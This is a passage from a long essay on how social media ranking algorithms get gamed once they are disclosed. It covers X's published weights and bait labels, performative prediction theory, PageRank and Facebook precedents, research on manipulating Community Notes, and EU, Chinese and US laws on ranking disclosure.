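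X then kept changing the weights. The most detailed account of the later releases comes from an X user who reads each one with the help of an AI model, and it is one person's interpretation of a large body of code. By this account, X raised the penalty for a predicted "not interested" four times, from −43.2 in August to −55.72 at the start of December. Over the same period, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, while the weight on a copied link stayed at 20.

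Between August and December, the weight on "not interested" grew by 29%, but the weight on likes grew by 42%. As a result, "not interested" fell from 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. A copied link fell from 40 times the weight of a like to 28. Creators who react to a single weight in each release can therefore misjudge whether an action has gained or lost influence relative to others.

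According to the same user, X added labels on 19 November for posts that push people to reply, share or click, but left them switched off. By early December, it was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts each time it built a feed. X's description of the label for replies reads, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." The labels for shares and clicks work the same way, and the one for shares also covers direct messages and copied links. The user thinks the labels are probably in force but can't confirm it because the public code doesn't include the final switch.

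The labels could make bait lower a post's score. In the example, one post scored 0.145 because the viewer was likely to copy its link. If the creator had begged for replies and shares, and X removed the credit for both, the score would drop to about 0.020, below the 0.055 it had before anyone tried to improve it.

Much depends on how accurately X can recognise bait. The writer thezvi, for instance, asks readers for thoughtful replies to his long articles, and a language model might label this as fishing for engagement. If X withholds the instructions for these labels, as it did for reply spam, creators will know the penalty for a label but will have to form new folk theories about which words trigger it.

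X has also had to adjust its spam rules to protect ordinary conversation. In late November, it stopped automatically labeling a reply as spam if the post it answered had mentioned the replier by name. This exemption didn't cover answers to people who had replied to you, as a test in X's code confirmed. About a week later, X extended the exemption to those answers and rewrote the test. Anyone following the code could see the change, whereas on another platform users might only have noticed that their replies were reaching more people.

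### Did publishing the weights cause this?

X published the weights in August, advice followed within days, and X introduced labels against engagement bait in November. This order fits the loop in which a platform discloses a rule, users exploit it and the platform changes its ranking. But X was already acting against bait by 16 July, when Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that the company was using Grok to find accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from its revenue-sharing scheme. The November labels may have continued that effort rather than responded to users exploiting the weights.

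Other changes could also have caused any difference between posts in June and posts in October. Two days before that report, Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, described a boost for people's replies under their friends' posts, which could have encouraged more replies. In September, X replaced its payments to creators.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of how people posted before and after 13 August. Bekavac and Mayer studied the code, not users' behaviour. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* mentions the new weights, but the posts it studies date from the period of the 2023 algorithm.

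The best clue so far that publishing the weights changed what creators do is a reference in X's later code to a check for "copy link bait". Creators had known since 2023 that replies counted for a lot, and they could see replies under their posts, but before August they had little reason to think that copying a link mattered. The check could mean that creators had read the weights and started asking people to copy links. It could also mean that X's engineers had just written a check for each action on the list. The reference alone doesn't show how many creators asked for copied links.

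Counting posts could help to answer this. If the weights changed behaviour, requests to copy a link should have become more common soon after 13 August. Requests for replies should have risen much less, or even fallen, because replies turned out to count for less than people thought. If both rose together, something else, such as the payments, would be a better explanation. Researchers would have to concentrate on the weeks before X changed its payments in September. They could also compare posts in different languages, since creators who heard about the weights later should have changed their posts later.

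## How platforms respond to gaming, and whether a public algorithm can withstand it

Within four months of publishing its ranking weights, X had changed several of them and begun labelling engagement bait. Google and Facebook had taken measures against gaming years earlier. Each measure changes what users do next, so the platform may have to respond again. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, studies whether this cycle ever stabilizes.

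### When a model changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a platform that expects people to watch a video for a long time will show it more prominently, which can lead people to watch more of it. Engineers then train the next model on that watch time.

Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data people produce while the platform uses that model. Retraining picks the settings that best fit the latest data:

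next θ = the settings with the lowest average error on D(current θ)

At a stable point, retraining changes nothing, because no other settings would fit the data better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people watch a video for 2 minutes plus half the time the platform predicts. If the platform first predicts 2 minutes, people watch for 3. It retrains and predicts 3, so they watch for 3.5, and the prediction keeps rising towards 4. At 4 minutes the prediction is correct, and retraining no longer changes it. But if each predicted minute added a full minute of watching, the prediction would rise by 2 minutes with each retraining and never stabilize.

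Retraining can also produce a repeating cycle. Suppose creators fake comments whenever the ranking relies on them. Retraining on the faked comments produces a model that ignores comments, so creators stop faking them. Comments become informative again, the next model relies on them, and the faking resumes. Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example in which retraining alternates between two models forever.

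They prove that retraining approaches a single stable point if ε < γ/β, which roughly means that users' reactions have to be mild. Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, β measures how strongly a shift in the data affects the model, and γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is 0.5, at most about 3% of the distance is left after five rounds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously also reach stability.

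*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that even when people react strongly to a feed, retraining can settle if the platform shrinks its predictions each time. This requires some part of people's behaviour to be independent of the model, such as the time they would spend on a good video wherever it appeared.

The basic version of the theory has limited application to feeds because it assumes that people always respond to a given model in the same way, whereas creators keep inventing tactics. Hardt finds that if responses keep changing, the starting model's influence can fade with retraining even though there is no fixed point to reach.

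### Why a stable feed can still be a bad one

A stable model fits the data it helped to produce, but that fit is little evidence that users are better off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing the platform observes there contradicts its model. For example, if people watch a recipe video to the end because its creator has held back the oven temperature, a stable model will correctly predict that they finish it.

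The feedback can also change which video wins. In Hardt's model, it can be stronger for some videos than for others. The table uses invented numbers for two videos.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes people would watch regardless of the prediction | 2 | 1.5 |
| Minutes added by each predicted minute | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Stable prediction | 4 | 5 |
| Stable prediction if the platform shrinks its predictions by half each round | 1.33 | 1.15 |

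Without the shrinking, video B ranks first, although people would watch A for longer if the ranking had no influence. Shrinking the predictions puts A back in first place but makes both predictions too low.

A stable model isn't always the most accurate one, and greater accuracy can be worse for users. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With numbers that fit their formula, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which is correct. A model that predicts 83% raises the true chance only to 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing the outcome "steering", as opposed to "learning". A feed might gain accuracy this way by turning occasional football viewers into people who watch little else.

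### What each response costs

Hiding the rule is the obvious response to gaming. It limited gaming in the Kenyan experiment, but it left honest Yelp reviewers guessing what the rule was, and it gradually fails as people infer it from the results.

A platform can instead change its weights often, so that what people have learned soon goes out of date. This probably favours professionals, who can follow every release, over beginners relying on last year's tips. It also makes the platform's data harder to interpret, since engineers can't easily tell whether users changed their behaviour because of the latest weights or the previous ones.

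Relying on signals that are hard to fake does less harm to openness, because knowing the rule doesn't make them any easier to fake. But the platform may have to ignore useful signals that are easy to fake, or demand proof of identity that some honest people can't provide.

Platforms can make gaming harder by choosing at random whose reactions count. An attacker with a thousand accounts can send all of them to one post, but can't make the platform pick them for a random sample. X's rule that a negative reaction counts only if the person saw the post in their home feed is a weaker version of this idea. A random sample is smaller than the full set of reactions, so the platform has to wait longer for a reliable answer, and some of the people it picks will have no interest in the post.

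Engineers can also predict how people will game a rule and train the model to allow for it. In the earlier example, raising the bar from 10 comments to 15 kept out the weak posts but forced some good authors to buy fake comments. This approach also depends on knowing what faking costs. But Perdomo and colleagues prove that, even without this knowledge, retraining alone leads to a rule that performs nearly as well as the best one if people's responses are mild enough.

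### Google's public PageRank score

In 2000, Google released a browser toolbar with a meter that showed the PageRank of any page as a number from 0 to 10. PageRank measures a page's importance by the links pointing to it. It was only one part of Google's ranking, so a page with a low score could outrank one with a high score. Search Engine Land's *RIP Google PageRank score* describes how people in search engine optimisation fixated on the number anyway, and networks formed to sell links that would raise it.

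Google penalised SearchKing, which ran a network that sold links. SearchKing sued and lost, but other networks replaced those Google caught. People also left links in blog comments, and in 2005 Google backed a tag called nofollow, which stops a link from passing on PageRank. Google (2013) was still warning websites against selling links. Its penalties included lowering the seller's visible PageRank score, which presumably made the seller's links less attractive to buyers.

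Google stopped updating the PageRank scores in its toolbar in 2013, and *Google Toolbar PageRank officially goes dark* (Schwartz, 2016) reports that they disappeared on 15 April 2016. According to Search Engine Watch's *Google is killing off PageRank from its Toolbar* (2016), Google said it wanted to avoid confusing people about how much the number mattered. Search Engine Land expected the trade in links to continue because everyone knew Google depended on links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2020) reports that Gary Illyes of Google said the company still used PageRank internally.

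Search Engine Land blames the public PageRank score for link spam, but some people would probably have bought links without it, because Google had also promoted PageRank in research papers and press releases. The score let buyers see how much a link from a given page might be worth and check later whether the purchase had worked. X's weights don't make this possible, because outsiders can't look up the score of a real post. The history of PageRank is therefore a stronger warning against publishing scores for individual posts than against publishing the formula behind them.

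### Facebook's demotion of engagement bait

Facebook kept its ranking signals and penalised an obvious way of exploiting them. Silverman and Huang (2017), in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, announced in December that Facebook would demote posts that goad people into liking, sharing or commenting, such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Staff had sorted hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model to recognise such bait. Pages that used it repeatedly would face a larger penalty, which Facebook phased in over several weeks to give publishers time to adapt.

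Silverman and Huang promised not to penalize posts that asked for help, advice or recommendations, such as an appeal about a missing child. But a request to share such an appeal can use the same words as engagement bait.

Facebook then kept extending the penalty, which began with posts in English. By June 2018 it covered 22 other languages, and Facebook added comments that November and the sound in videos in January 2019. Creators may have moved their bait to places the model didn't check, or Facebook may have started with the easiest cases. The announcement gives no figures for how much bait there was before or after.

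The penalty also had a larger weakness, because a model that detects requests would miss posts like BuzzFeed's, which drew angry comments without asking for any. X's bait labels could have the same weakness if they catch only posts that push people to reply.

### A public algorithm that looks for agreement

Community Notes on X is a hard test of whether a public algorithm can resist gaming. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. It publishes the code, and publishes the ratings after 48 hours, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

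Twitter launched the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, 84% of a note's ratings had to be favourable, and researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could abuse this. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it:

predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater term is higher for people who rate generously. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, placing raters and notes on a scale that usually corresponds to political left and right. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive, so the model attributes some of the rater's approval to shared views. The note term captures the approval that viewpoints and generosity don't explain,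 and it generally must be above 0.40 for the note to appear.

The invented example below compares two notes. It assumes a general mean of 0.17, raters of average generosity, and two groups equally far from the middle of the scale. It leaves out a correction that pulls the estimates towards zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 100 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
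| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Share of all ratings | 91% | 80% |
| Passes the old 84% rule | Yes | No |
| Average of the two groups' ratings | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Note term | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Passes the 0.40 threshold | No | Yes |

If another 1,000 left-leaning raters approved of note A, its overall approval would rise to 99%, but its note term would stay at 0.33. One side therefore can't raise a note's term just by adding more raters, even if all of them have read the code.

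### Faking agreement and blocking notes

Attackers who understand the model can instead try to make their own votes look like agreement between opponents. In *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Stanford University and X tested how vulnerable the model was to this by running simulations on X's real ratings. Up to 10.7% of the notes that scored below the median could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings, but none of the notes that the algorithm had classed as unhelpful could have. The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score.

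These figures cover only the core model. X also looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, checks what happens to a note without the most active raters' ratings, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. Selvam and colleagues estimate that faking agreement on one note would cost about $30 without these safeguards, nearly all of it for maintaining accounts with verified phone numbers.

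They then considered how to make such attacks harder. Stricter identity checks would exclude some honest contributors, and tests to keep out bots would slow ratings down. A higher threshold would delay good notes. Withholding the data would make attacks harder to plan, but it would also end the openness that made the study possible.

The most promising option was to let only a randomly selected share of contributors influence a note. If that share were 1%, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000. X adopted a less restrictive version before the study came out. Everyone can still rate any note, but X holds a note back if its score differs too much from the score based only on ratings X requested. X could publish this safeguard because it doesn't rely on secrecy.

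Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's public code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. When about 20% of raters worked together to mark down helpful notes from one side, none of those notes appeared, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or chose notes along political lines, as few as 5% of raters working together could block most of the targeted notes. X's filter removes raters who often disagree with the final outcome, but a large enough group can avoid removal by changing that outcome.

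Recruiting 5% of all raters would be difficult on a system with more than a million raters. But attackers might not need that many, because a small share of raters provide most of the ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) finds that the most active 10% provide 61.5% of ratings, and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that very active raters are also more polarised.

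An attack of this kind doesn't require knowledge of the code. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a channel on the messaging app Telegram that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a displayed note as unhelpful. The note lost its status about a day later. The journalists found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another. They can't show that subscribers caused the change. Displayed notes attract more ratings anyway, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) links the disappearance of notes to polarised rating among ordinary contributors.

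Bias among honest raters also suppressed helpful notes in Truong and colleagues' simulations. Even without attackers, the algorithm withheld roughly 40% of helpful notes in mild conditions, and more than 80% when some raters were much more generous than others. The simulations rest on assumptions about how people rate, but the researchers could run the real algorithm. They couldn't run Meta's or TikTok's versions, which use the same core algorithm, because neither company publishes its code or data.

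Public code also lets outsiders suggest fixes. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes giving unreliable raters less weight. In tests with up to 100,000 simulated bad raters, its measure of quality ranked an honest rater above a bad one at least 95% of the time. The bad raters weren't coordinating, so they were easier to spot than a coordinated group would be. In comments published by the Oversight Board (2025), researchers said public criticism of slow notes had led X to test a new scoring method in November 2025.

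### When raters learn to agree

A defence against bad raters can also change how honest ones rate. In September 2022, Twitter began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched each note's final status, and required new contributors to reach a minimum score before writing notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after this change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

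The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity, meaning that people rated notes the way they expected the majority to. Another possible explanation is that people became fairer to the other side, as the system is supposed to encourage, but two other findings favour conformity. The share of posts that received a successful note rose by 13.7 percentage points for uncontroversial topics but by only 6.5 for controversial ones, and minority raters shifted away from controversial notes more than other raters did. However, Twitter relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and Musk bought the company that October, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole change.

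If raters did conform, the system was heading for a bad equilibrium, because a contributor who guesses the outcome and votes for it makes that outcome more likely, and is then scored as having shown good judgement. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest judging raters by how consistent they are, so that someone who reliably disagrees with the majority keeps their influence. In their tests, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%.

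### Why a feed is different

Community Notes can be cautious because most notes never need to appear. Fortune (2025) reports an analysis that found more than 90% of 1.76 million notes were never published. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for published notes. A feed has to show something as soon as the viewer opens the app, and by the next day many posts are no longer worth showing.

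The system also gives each note one score for everyone, which Wojcik and colleagues contrast with the usual practice of personalising recommendations. A single score suits corrections, which should make sense to both sides, but a feed that required chess fans and football fans to agree would hide videos that only one group enjoys. Selvam and colleagues warn that even for notes, adding more dimensions to the viewpoint scale could lead the algorithm to look for agreement between people who differ in their taste for humour or writing style. Entertainment involves many such differences, and there is no obvious reason to reward posts that bridge them.

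Community Notes also uses different signals from feeds. Contributors answer a direct question about whether a note helps, and *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) lists the conditions they must meet, including six months on X and a verified phone number. Feeds learn mostly from likes and watch time, which people provide without judging anything. A feed that asked every viewer to register and rate posts would collect far fewer signals.

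Looking for agreement may still suit political posts. In June 2025, X began a pilot in which selected contributors rated ordinary posts. The ratings were meant to help X build an open-source algorithm for finding posts liked by people with different perspectives, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). Social Media Today reported that X said the ratings wouldn't affect any post's reach, but that it might later use them to highlight posts.

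Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed real feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension gave 9,386 people either their normal feed or one of five alternatives. One replaced political posts with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. On average, the five alternatives reduced hostility towards the other party by 0.03 standard deviations, which is very small. People given these feeds spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and they reported slightly fewer good experiences.

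The experiment shows that such a feed needn't drive people away, but it didn't test whether the feed would withstand gaming. Creators had no reason to adapt to an extension that only a few thousand people used. If a platform adopted the same ranking and published it, creators would start tailoring posts to what the language model predicts both parties will like. Attackers on Community Notes have to build up accounts with convincing histories on both sides, whereas a creator could test drafts on a similar language model for almost nothing.

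## What the law requires platforms to tell users

X chose to publish its ranking weights, which is much more than the main laws on ranking disclosure in the European Union, China and the United States require. The most detailed of these laws is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) (final text, Council of the EU, 2022). It requires platforms to give different information about their ranking algorithms, which it calls "recommender systems", to users, regulators and researchers.

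### The main parameters

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the criteria that matter most in choosing what a user sees and give reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options users have to change these parameters. Small companies are exempt unless their platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

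A platform can meet these requirements without giving any numbers. The law firm Freshfields notes in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* that Article 27 does not require platforms to list every parameter. A list of factors in rough order of importance, like the one TikTok gave in 2020, comes close to what Article 27 requires.

Article 27 also doesn't specify how to decide which criteria are "most significant". X gives copying a link 40 times the weight of a like, but people copy links so rarely that the chance of a like can still add more to a post's score, as it did in the earlier worked example. A platform that judged significance by how much each reaction adds to the score could list likes and leave out copied links. A creator looking for the most valuable reaction to fake would then not learn from the list that copying a link has the largest weight.

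Article 27 contains no exemption for information that people could use to game the ranking. Platforms hardly need one, because the article requires them to disclose so little. Clayton Bax, writing for Onyx Digital Intelligence, concludes that X could lawfully withhold the instructions for its spam detector because the act did not require X to publish them.

The act is stricter about advertisements. Article 26 requires platforms to let viewers reach the main reasons for seeing an ad directly from the ad. For ordinary posts, the explanation can stay in the terms and conditions. This fits Guo and Wei's finding that apps put explanations beside ads far more often than beside recommended posts. Some platforms explained their ads before the act existed, so the law may not have caused this difference, but it gives platforms little reason to put explanations beside posts too.

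### Reasons for a demotion

Under Article 17, a platform that demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must send the author a statement of reasons. The act's recitals, which explain its purpose, list shadowbanning as one way of restricting a post's visibility.

If a platform decides that a video breaks its rule against misleading health claims and stops recommending it to strangers, it must tell the creator that it has demoted the video, which rule it applied and what facts it relied on. It must also say whether software made or helped make the decision, how long the demotion lasts if that is relevant, and how to challenge it. The creator then has at least six months to complain for free, and the platform can't let software alone decide the complaint. The creator can also go to an independent dispute body, but its decisions don't bind the platform.

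A platform owes a creator no explanation if her video ranks low because the model predicts that viewers will skip it. If her views halve and she receives no notice, the platform may not have demoted her posts for breaking a rule, or it may have done so without sending the required notice. The right to complain doesn't cover rankings based on such predictions either, which may help explain why Guo and Wei found that apps rarely offer a way to contest a ranking.

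Some measures are hard to classify under Article 17. When X labels a post as engagement bait, the post loses the credit it would get for predicted replies. If X's terms forbid such bait, this looks like a demotion that requires a statement of reasons. But if X treats the label as a way to make its predictions more useful, it could argue that Article 17 doesn't apply. Platforms therefore have an incentive to describe penalties as ordinary ranking. Where Article 17 does apply, X's downloadable file of monthly label totals would be too general to replace a statement of reasons.

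Article 17 exempts platforms from giving reasons when they restrict "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the recitals link to bots, fake accounts and other deceptive uses of a service. This stops commercial spammers from using the notices to learn which messages a filter catches. The exemption covers only commercial content, so on a literal reading a political group running hundreds of fake accounts would still be entitled to reasons if the platform had its contact details.

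The platform can still limit what such a group learns, because a statement has to be only as precise "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". The platform could name the rule against fake accounts without listing the signals it used to detect them. But that wording doesn't mention gaming, and a platform that relied on it to send everyone the same vague sentence would defeat the article's purpose, which is to let people contest the decision.

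Platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can use it to count how often platforms report demoting posts, and under which rules. Spammers would learn more from the statements they receive than from the database, because they know exactly what they posted.

### A feed without profiling

Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling here means using personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. An unofficial compliance guide, *Recommender systems*, gives a chronological feed, a random selection and a ranking by overall popularity as examples that would comply.

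Article 38 gives viewers a choice rather than information, and choosing a feed without profiling can partly replace strategic engagement. The chess fan in Haupt and colleagues' model skips dog videos so that the platform won't mistake her for a football fan. In a feed without profiling, she can watch them without affecting what it shows her next. However, Article 38 doesn't stop the platform from learning from those views for her personalised feed, so she may still have reason to be careful if she switches between the two.

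The alternatives also differ in how easily creators can game them. Creators can game a chronological feed by posting often, and a feed ranked by overall popularity by buying likes, which moves their posts up for everyone. X's personalised ranking is harder to exploit this way because bought likes help only if they change the model's predictions about other viewers. A viewer who chooses a popularity ranking to avoid profiling may therefore see more posts from creators who game the ranking.

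Under Article 27, a platform that offers several rankings must let users switch between them directly from the part of the app where the ranking appears. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the Facebook and Instagram feeds that aren't based on profiling easier to reach. It also ordered Meta to stop returning people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal. If an app resets people's choice of feed, the number using the unprofiled feed on a given day would understate how many had wanted it.

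### What regulators and researchers can see

Article 40 covers much more of how the ranking works, but the information goes to fewer people. The Commission and the national regulator in the country where a very large platform is based can demand data to check whether the platform complies with the act. They can also require it to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender systems. That could include the weights and the results of internal experiments, which users have no right to see.

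Researchers can get unpublished data too, if the national regulator approves them. They must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and use it to study the risks large platforms create in the EU or the measures meant to reduce those risks. A separate provision gives a wider group of researchers access to data already public on the platform, such as posts and their view counts.

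A platform can ask the regulator to change an approved researcher's data request if granting it would create significant security vulnerabilities or endanger confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform must propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides. Bax considers this the closest thing in the act to an exemption based on the risk of gaming, and points out that it doesn't apply to Articles 17 and 27.

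Information that helps people game a ranking isn't obviously a security vulnerability. X might find it awkward to argue that it is, because in 2023 it told the maintainers of a vulnerability database that letting mass blocks and reports affect ranking was a design decision. The trade secrets ground is probably easier to use, since ranking weights are commercially valuable whether or not anyone would exploit them. Sharing data with a small group of approved researchers who hold it securely would help spammers much less than publishing the weights.

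### An exemption for manipulation

An older EU law, the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation of 2019, requires online marketplaces and similar services to tell the businesses that sell through them which main parameters determine ranking, and why those parameters matter. Search engines have a similar duty towards websites. Under Article 5(6), neither has to disclose algorithms, or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

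This exemption always lets a company keep the algorithm itself secret, but to withhold anything else, the company needs more than a suspicion that somebody might exploit it. If a marketplace ranks sellers partly by delivery speed, for example, sellers who learn this may deliver faster, which helps customers, so the exemption would not justify keeping it secret. The exemption fits much better if the marketplace also removes fake reviews by looking for several written from one device, because telling sellers this would help dishonest ones avoid detection by using more devices.

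The exemption would cover only part of a social media feed. The regulation can apply to a shop that sells through its social media page, but it concerns how platforms rank goods and services, which don't include posts such as a comedian's videos. The exemption also refers to search results, so a platform would have to argue that a feed counts as search results.

The regulation may not last, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the repeal among the package's contents, and the repeal was still in a revised text of June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026). The regulation was therefore still in force that month, with its repeal under negotiation.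 A separate package with a similar name, which Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026, amends the EU's AI Act, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the EU's Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation's definitions of services such as search engines, and argues that lawmakers would have to renegotiate that act before repealing the regulation. A document published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official gazette, calls for keeping several protections, including the duty to warn business users before terms change. Those terms must include the ranking parameters, so the duty can alert sellers to a ranking change before they see its effect on their sales.

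If the repeal goes through, the DSA will still require social media platforms to disclose how they rank content, with no general exemption for information that could help people game the ranking. The lack of an exemption matters little while platforms can comply by listing broad factors. It would matter more if courts or regulators interpreted "main parameters" to include the weight given to each factor.

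### Enforcement up to December 2026

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. It found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, that its archive of advertisements was unreliable and not transparent enough, and that it had failed to give researchers access to data they were entitled to. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) does not include ranking among the breaches it describes.

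The finding on researchers' access to data is the most relevant to ranking. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that researchers could no longer collect data independently and that X's procedure for granting access was full of obstacles. X had 90 working days to fix this. Without data on real posts, outsiders can read X's ranking code but can't check whether it matches what appears in people's feeds.

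A separate investigation does concern X's ranking. The Commission opened it in December 2023 and extended it on 26 January 2026, six days after X released its new code, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The extension covers X's switch to ranking based on its language model, Grok. It relies mainly on Articles 34 and 35, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. These articles require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create for society, so a platform could publish all its code and still break them.

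On the same day, the Commission began investigating whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's image tools before deploying them. The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which of their services to include in these reports. The same discretion could weaken oversight of ranking, because a platform could define its recommender system narrowly and leave out a spam detector or labelling model that also affects how widely posts are shown.

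In February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July, it made much the same complaint about Meta's Instagram and Facebook (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Both findings were provisional, so the companies could respond before the Commission decided.

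In a preliminary finding on 6 November 2026, the European Commission challenged how TikTok ranks videos. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a person interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. This can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but investigators concluded that it hadn't analysed them properly or set adequate safeguards. The company could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

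Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, also traces this finding to Articles 34 and 35 and expects it to affect other very large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission objects to the ranking's effects on people, regardless of what TikTok tells them about it. A viewer may understand that watching sad videos brings more of them and still find it hard to stop. These cases therefore do not settle how much detail Article 27 requires.

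### China's rules

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, give users protections similar to those in the European rules. Providers must tell people clearly that they use algorithmic recommendation, and publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings in a suitable form. They must also offer an option that doesn't target personal characteristics, or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users can select or delete the tags that the service uses to describe them. Instagram later offered a similar control called Your Algorithm.

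The Chinese state receives more information than users do. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and submit an assessment of their own security. The public can look up registered algorithms, but the entries are short descriptions that would be little help to anyone trying to game the algorithms.

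The rules also bar providers from using algorithms to create fake accounts or produce fake likes, comments and reposts. Because the ban applies to the companies that run the services, it wouldn't by itself cover creators who agree to like one another's posts by hand.

Platforms have since published somewhat more than general principles. In 2025, Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, launched a website explaining that it multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a value for that action. X uses the same basic formula, but Douyin didn't publish its values. Creators could learn from the website that the ranking relies on predictions, which X's users often misunderstood, but not which reaction to seek.

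*The Legal Issue of Deterrence of Algorithmic Control of Digital Platforms* (Kharitonova, Malik and Yang, 2023) compares China, the EU, Russia and India and finds that disclosure requirements are expanding in all four, although the amount of public information varies. Russia concentrates on news services and video hosting, and India on social media, while China and the EU cover platforms more broadly.

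### American states and the First Amendment

In the United States, the main attempts to require disclosure have come from the states. Companies have challenged them under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. A law requiring platforms to explain their rankings can therefore be unconstitutional.

A 2021 Texas law requires large platforms to publish how they select and promote content and how they use ranking algorithms, in enough detail for users to make an informed choice about using the platform. Florida's law of the same year would require platforms to notify users they ban or shadowban and give them a "thorough rationale". In 2022, one federal appeals court blocked the rationale requirement as too burdensome for platforms that make millions of such decisions, while another upheld the Texas law.

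In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might apply to. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Most feeds both predict what a viewer will click and demote posts that break the platform's rules.

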